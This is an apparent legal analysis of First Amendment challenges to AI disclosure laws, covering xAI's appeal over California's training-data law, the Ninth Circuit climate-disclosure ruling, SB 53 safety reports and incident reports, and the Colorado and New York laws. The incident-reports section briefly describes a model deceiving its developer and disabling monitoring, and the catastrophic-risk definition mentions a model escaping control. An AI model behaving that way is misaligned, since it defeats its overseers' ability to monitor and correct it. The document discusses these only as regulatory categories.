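xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom," according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. It argues that a training-data summary proposes no transaction and so cannot be commercial speech, and it cites a 2001 Supreme Court opinion for that definition. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology points out that the opinion says commercial speech is "usually" defined that way, and that xAI left the word out. The omission weakens xAI's argument, although "usually" doesn't tell a court how much further the category extends.

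xAI made a better argument in its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which backed the drug companies challenging *Stolfi* at the Supreme Court. It argued that if a fact becomes commercial speech because it might affect a purchase, almost anything a company knows will qualify. Shoppers would like to know, for example, how Hermès decides who may buy a Birkin bag, or whether a carmaker privately thinks a competitor's SUV is better than its own. Kavanaugh had the same worry about the meat labels in 2014.

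California's supporters need a limit on what a state can make companies disclose, and the nonprofit's comparison with ingredient lists suggests one. A state could require a company to disclose what went into a product but not its private opinions or sales strategy. xAI had also compared training data to ingredients at the hearing before Bernal, while arguing that the information was a trade secret. Ingredient lists and dataset lists both describe what the maker used, but the comparison isn't exact. A person with a peanut allergy can confidently act on an ingredient list, whereas nobody can predict a chatbot's answers from a list of its datasets.

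In its Supreme Court brief, xAI lists its training data with Coca-Cola's secret formula as information that states might force companies to reveal. But a can of Coke lists its ingredients without revealing the recipe, because the words "natural flavors" cover the secret part. A summary as general as OpenAI's may similarly protect a developer. xAI replies that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

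California says that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. If the state's lawyers argue that a few broad categories are enough to comply with the law, they will find it harder to prove that the summaries help customers choose between models, but demanding more detail would strengthen xAI's trade-secret claim. This problem would largely disappear under *Zauderer*, which requires much less proof of usefulness.

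xAI also says that it has no economic motive to publish the summaries. The Ninth Circuit had counted the absence of such a motive against California's social media reports in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. The nonprofit answers that drug companies have no economic reason to advertise side effects either, and that a company's reluctance can't decide the matter, since governments have to compel only the disclosures that companies would rather avoid. That seems right. But a list of side effects normally accompanies a drug, while a dataset summary may sit on a web page that few customers visit. The distance from the sale is a better argument for xAI than its lack of motive.

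xAI's last argument on this claim is that *Zauderer* covers only corrections to misleading advertising. Because the Ninth Circuit has already rejected that reading, a three-judge panel would normally have to reject it too. Sokhansanj thought the company's theories were aimed at the appeals courts and possibly the Supreme Court, which remains free to adopt the narrower rule.

Both sides have also questioned the test that Bernal chose. The nonprofit says courts should use *Central Hudson* for restrictions on commercial speech, or for required disclosures that do not qualify for *Zauderer*. In its Supreme Court brief, xAI argues that strict scrutiny should apply because the Court has never used the relaxed commercial-speech test for compelled speech. This claim is hard to reconcile with *NIFLA* and the glyphosate case, in which the courts applied intermediate scrutiny to compelled notices.

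California told the court that the summaries were "classic commercial speech," according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, also supports the state. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief arguing for a relaxed test when a law promotes accurate information about commercial products, and for upholding AB 2013 because xAI hasn't shown an undue burden. The institute adds that transparency helps people make decisions "as both consumers and citizens." Helping people as citizens is an awkward reason to apply a rule that covers only commercial speech, though information that matters to citizens may be the more valuable kind.

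### Dataset size and intended purpose

The arguments apply differently to different parts of the summary. The size of a dataset is a number, and the law accepts ranges, or estimates for datasets that keep changing. Reporting it doesn't require a developer to take a position on any public dispute. Under *Zauderer*, California would probably win on this item unless xAI could show that even a broad range would reveal something valuable to competitors.

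It is less clear whether the number of data points helps anyone. The statute doesn't define a "data point," which could be a word, a document or an image, so two companies could report very different figures for similar collections. More data also doesn't guarantee a better model. Under *Central Hudson*, xAI could fairly ask how such a figure directly advances consumers' understanding. The state would have a better answer if it required every developer to count the same way.

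The item about purpose may tell a customer more than a figure in the trillions would. For example, a developer might say it included medical journals to improve answers about health. But this item requires a company to connect its data to its goals, and in *X Corp.* the Ninth Circuit treated a platform's reasons for its policies differently from the policies themselves. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology replies that a system's purpose isn't controversial, and that developers can use their own words.

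That reply works for most datasets. "We used computer code so that the system could help programmers" is a factual statement about a product, even though it gives a reason. The reply works less well for a company with broader aims, such as xAI, which says it builds tools to "assist humanity in its quest for understanding and knowledge." Explaining how a collection of news articles serves that purpose could require xAI to take a view about which sources lead people to the truth. California can reduce this risk by accepting short, functional answers. If it rejected such an answer and demanded a fuller justification, xAI would have a much stronger claim than it has now.

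### The November hearing

The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to a Reuters report that Popular AI cited. Her question concerns the weakness that xAI identified in the *Stolfi* test, but it is weak evidence of how she will vote, because judges also ask hard questions of the side they favor.

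The court had not published a decision by November 28. It could uphold Bernal's refusal because the evidence is incomplete, without deciding which test applies. The nonprofit has asked it to go further and rule that *Zauderer* applies and that AB 2013 satisfies it. A ruling for xAI could also be narrow, because the company challenges the law under the First Amendment only as it applies to xAI. But if the judges held that product disclosures fall outside commercial speech unless they propose a sale, many other laws would face strict scrutiny. Bernal has paused the case in his court until the appeal ends, and developers must keep posting their summaries in the meantime.

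## Model cards and safety reports after the climate disclosure ruling of November 2026

The *Stolfi* test that Judge Bernal applied to AI training data comes from a dispute over drug prices. A 2018 Oregon law requires manufacturers that sharply raise the price of an expensive drug to report their costs, revenue and profit to the state, along with the factors behind the increase. The state publishes much of this information. PhRMA, the drug makers' trade association, sued, and a trial judge ruled for it under the First Amendment.

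The Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), in an opinion by Judge Lucy Koh. The court treated the reports as commercial speech because they contained "product-specific economic information" about drugs on the market, according to the court staff's summary, which PhRMA (2026) attached to its Supreme Court petition. The law passed intermediate scrutiny, so the court didn't decide whether the easier *Zauderer* test applied.

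*Stolfi* helps states defend AI reporting requirements because the court treated Oregon drug manufacturers' reports as commercial speech, even though the manufacturers must send them to a state agency and explain why a price rose.

PhRMA's petition in *PhRMA v. O'Day* contests that classification. In June 2026 the Supreme Court asked the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Court, for views on the case. The request doesn't decide whether the Court will hear the case, but if the Justices took it and limited commercial speech to advertisements and offers, they would also undercut the part of the Ninth Circuit's climate ruling that California won.

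### Emissions figures and climate forecasts

In 2023 California became the first state to require large companies to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions and climate-related financial risks (Stempel, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, 2026). The emissions law, SB 253, covers about 1,971 companies with annual revenue above $1 billion, and the risk law, SB 261, covers about 2,675 with revenue above $500 million, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

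Business groups asked for a preliminary injunction against both laws, but Judge Otis Wright refused in August 2025, treating all the reports as commercial speech. According to Justia's *U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit* (2026), he applied both *Zauderer* and intermediate scrutiny to the emissions law. On appeal, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Opening Brief* (2025) argued that neither law regulates commercial speech and that both fail strict scrutiny.

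On November 9, 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a divided Ninth Circuit panel ruled partly for each side. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for the majority, held that figures for emissions from a company's own operations (Scope 1) and from the energy it buys (Scope 2) were commercial speech because they were facts about the company that mattered to investors. She compared them to "product warnings in capital markets" (quoted in WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed*, 2026) and noted that no company had to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy.

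Nguyen applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether *Zauderer* would have been enough. California had substantial interests in informing investors and reducing emissions, and it had studies showing that emissions fell by about 7 to 8 percent under similar mandatory reporting. She rejected the state's third interest, preventing misleading environmental claims, because the evidence did not show that companies that talked about climate change routinely misled people, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). If the Supreme Court ever limits *Zauderer* to disclosures that prevent deception, even plain emissions figures like these may not qualify.

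Supply-chain emissions (Scope 3) come from sources that a company doesn't own or control, such as its suppliers' factories and its customers' use of its products. Nguyen held that these figures were too far removed from the company's own operations and financing to be commercial speech, so the requirement to disclose them faced strict scrutiny and probably failed it. Companies would have to collect the data from others or estimate it from industry averages, and neither method was accurate enough to justify the requirement when the state could produce estimates itself or encourage voluntary reports. The Chamber had made a similar argument about state estimates against the Scope 1 and 2 requirement and lost. The outcomes differ partly because Scope 3 faced a stricter test, and partly because a company knows how much fuel it burns but may know little more than the state does about a supplier's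 supplier.

The court rejected the climate-risk reporting requirement entirely. It required companies to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to judge how climate change should affect their strategy. Nguyen described these predictions and judgments as "subjective ideological assessments" and thought California could have encouraged voluntary disclosure or regulated emissions directly.

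Judge Mark Bennett agreed with part of the result and dissented from the rest. The court decided only which claims are likely to succeed, and the trial court must determine whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without the supply-chain requirement. A petition asking a larger panel to rehear the case was generally due around November 23. Climate Litigation Database's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez* listed no such petition as of November 18.

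At the January hearing, the panel had tried to separate standardized data from narrative that depends on judgment, according to FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument* (2026). That distinction is useful but can't fully explain the ruling. Investors care about financial risk at least as much as tons of carbon dioxide, and federal securities law has long required public companies to describe the main risks to their business. If every compelled prediction were noncommercial, much of that system would be constitutionally vulnerable. The majority's stronger ground is that SB 261 combined prediction with a politically divisive subject and a question about what a company ought to do. An AI safety report always involves prediction, but whether it also involves the other two elements depends on the item.

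### Which parts of SB 53 resemble emissions figures

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of "frontier" models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. No court has decided how the First Amendment applies to the law, so this section infers how its requirements would fare from the Ninth Circuit's other cases.

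With each new model, a developer must publish its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. These facts resemble an ordinary product label more than emissions figures do. For example, a customer who needs a model that works in Korean can use the list of languages to choose one.

Challengers would have the strongest case against the two items on uses and restrictions. A developer's restrictions might include a ban on "hateful" uses, and the Ninth Circuit was wary in *X Corp. v. Bonta* of making platforms explain how they treat hate speech. But SB 53 has no list of sensitive categories, and a developer reports, in its own words, whatever general restrictions it has chosen. Requiring developers to disclose these basic facts would probably pass both *Zauderer* and intermediate scrutiny.

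The safety framework is a harder case. A large developer must write, publish and follow a document describing how it decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and who in the company is responsible.

California's best argument is that the framework describes the developer's own procedures, and whether a developer brings in outside evaluators is a matter of fact. The state also sets no threshold for danger, so a developer can choose one that reflects its own views. The duty to follow the framework regulates the developer's conduct, much as a food-safety rule can require a factory to keep a written plan and follow it.

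The best reply comes from SB 261, which also required companies to describe, in their own words, the measures they had taken to reduce their risks. The Ninth Circuit still found all of it likely unconstitutional. On this view, a developer's definition of a catastrophic capability is no more a historical fact than a company's account of how climate change will affect its strategy. A developer that considers AI catastrophe far-fetched would have to write at length about a danger it doesn't believe in, under headings chosen by the state.

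The parts of the framework probably need separate analysis. Statements about security practices, outside testing and internal responsibility look like facts about the company's operations. The threshold for danger looks like a judgment, though one that engineers make about their own product. A court that treated the framework as a single piece of speech might well apply strict scrutiny to all of it. But *Sanchez* separated different kinds of emissions within one law, and a court could do the same here.

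### Test results and risk assessments

When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. It can put them in a system card, the longer form of model card that many developers already publish. SB 53 broadly defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons such as biological or nuclear ones, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control.

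If a developer gives its model 40 simulated hacking tasks and the model completes nine, that score is a fact about the developer's own product. The test has already happened, and another laboratory with the same tasks and setup could check the result. In these respects the score resembles a Scope 1 figure, and it is more closely connected to a product on sale than a factory's emissions are.

A model's test score is less standardized than an emissions figure. Companies report emissions in a common unit by established methods, but SB 53 doesn't specify which tests to run or how to score them. A model may complete nine tasks with one set of tools and 20 with another. A challenger could argue that the choice of test is an opinion about what is dangerous. That seems too strong to me as a general claim, because crash-test ratings and fuel-economy figures also depend on a choice of test. The argument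 becomes more persuasive if the state treats an unstandardized score as proof that a model is unsafe.

The summary of the risk assessment involves more than reporting the score, because a developer may have to explain why nine completed tasks mean that the model is, or isn't, likely to help cause a billion-dollar cyberattack. Specialists disagree about how to make that forecast. A challenger would cite the glyphosate case and add that people now dispute the danger of AI catastrophe on political as well as scientific grounds.

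California can answer that its weedkiller warning put the state's message on someone else's product, whereas an AI developer reports its own conclusion and may report that the risk is negligible. That difference only partly helps the state, because companies also wrote their own conclusions under SB 261. California's better argument is that SB 53 requires a developer to assess what a product might do, which is closer to an engineer's report on a bridge. The law doesn't require the developer to predict legislation or public opinion, or to explain how concern about AI should change its business model. The Ninth Circuit's remark in *NetChoice v. Bonta* about risk disclosures also helps the state.

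Even so, this is the published item most likely to face strict scrutiny. California could reduce that risk by accepting a short account of the tests, the results and the developer's conclusion, without requiring a broader defense of the decision to release the model.

Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Customers can't buy a model that a company keeps for its own staff, so these summaries aren't connected to a customer's purchase. The state would have to tie the summaries to investors instead, as it did with emissions disclosures, but investors don't receive them. The summaries are therefore a poor fit for the category of commercial speech, even though the state may have an especially good reason to want them.

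### Incident reports

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most of the definition covers events that have already caused harm, such as a model theft or a loss of control over a model that led to death or injury. As with emissions, these events are in the past and the company is well placed to describe them.

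One category requires more judgment. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer can confirm from a log that a model disabled a monitor, but it is harder to determine whether this was deception and how much it raised the chance of a catastrophe. A developer could object that it has to use the state's alarming language to describe what it considers an ordinary software fault. The state could reduce that problem by letting the developer dispute the event's significance when reporting it.

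Incident reports have a different weakness under *Stolfi* and *Sanchez* because they are confidential. Oregon publishes much of its drug-price information, and investors can read emissions reports, but SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law. It is hard to argue that a confidential report helps anyone decide what to buy. Still, regulators in many industries require accident reports, and a court would probably be reluctant to endanger all of those requirements. It might uphold SB 53's requirement as an ordinary part of safety regulation without calling the reports commercial speech, but neither the climate ruling nor the drug-price ruling contains that reasoning.

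### The arguments under strict scrutiny

California's simplest defense is that safety reports, unlike supply-chain emissions reports, concern the developer's own product. But the climate-risk reports also concerned each company's own business, and the court still ruled against requiring them.

The state could also argue that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest. A court would very likely agree, but in *Sanchez* the supply-chain requirement failed even though the court assumed California's interests were compelling. The state had no evidence that such reporting reduced emissions. For AI, the state would struggle to produce a figure like the 7 to 8 percent, because catastrophes are rare and SB 53 is less than a year old. It would need other evidence, such as cases in which outside researchers used a published report to find a flaw that the developer then fixed.

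Developers may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must generally explain the redaction and keep the unredacted version for five years. Oregon's law instead allows the state to publish drug makers' trade secrets when the public interest requires it. Allowing redaction reduces the burden of disclosure and weakens a claim that the state is taking a company's property, but it does little to address a developer's objection to being made to express an opinion.

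Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks and model reports before SB 53 existed. That suggests the work is manageable and the documents have some value to the companies or their customers. But a company that chooses to speak keeps its right to stop, and *Sanchez* treated voluntary disclosure as a less restrictive alternative. A challenger could ask why California needs to compel reports that developers already publish. The state answers that a company can leave the worst result out of a voluntary report, or skip the report when a competitor is about to release a model first.

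SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Under the two rules together, a developer must make a forecast and may then have to defend it against the state. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a court would probably consider this exception important.

The first of the challengers' three main alternatives is confidential reporting, which would inform regulators without making a developer address the public. California already uses it for incidents and internal models, so the state can't easily call it unworkable and would have to show why the other disclosures need to be public. It has a reasonable case, because customers decide whether to use a model in a hospital or a bank, and independent researchers can find mistakes that a small state office would miss. Confidentiality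 would also only partly solve the challengers' problem, since the reports in *NetChoice v. Bonta* were confidential too.

California could instead test the models itself, as Nguyen suggested it could estimate supply-chain emissions. The state's best argument under strict scrutiny is that its own laboratory, examining only the public version of a model, would miss much of what SB 53 is meant to reveal. An AI developer has the unreleased model, the test records and the logs, whereas the companies in the climate case, like the state, lacked the emissions information.

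The remaining alternative is to require particular safeguards, just as the state could limit emissions directly. This would compel less speech but might burden developers far more. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which had stricter safety duties, in 2024, and SB 53 was the lighter replacement. It would be odd if the First Amendment led California back toward a law like SB 1047, though courts applying strict scrutiny consider the burden on speech rather than the total cost to a business.

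### Colorado and New York

xAI's 2026 suit over Colorado's AI Act involves a law with a closer resemblance to SB 261. The 2024 act concerned AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. It required developers to publish a statement on how they managed "known or reasonably foreseeable" risks of algorithmic discrimination. People disagree about what counts as discrimination for political and moral reasons as well as technical ones, so a developer would have a stronger claim that such a statement compels a value judgment. An assessment of whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent is less exposed to that objection.

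As amended, New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's SB 53. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and places oversight in a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, rather than California's usual 15 days, so they may have to describe an event before they understand its cause. That increases the burden and the risk of error, but developers can also keep an early report closer to what happened and leave interpretation for later.

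The larger difference may be which circuit's precedent applies. Federal courts in New York follow the Second Circuit, which is not bound by *Sanchez* and has applied *Zauderer* to disclosure requirements that aren't aimed at preventing deception. If developers challenged both laws, a judge in New York could uphold a risk summary requirement under the lenient test while a judge in California applied strict scrutiny to one with nearly the same wording.
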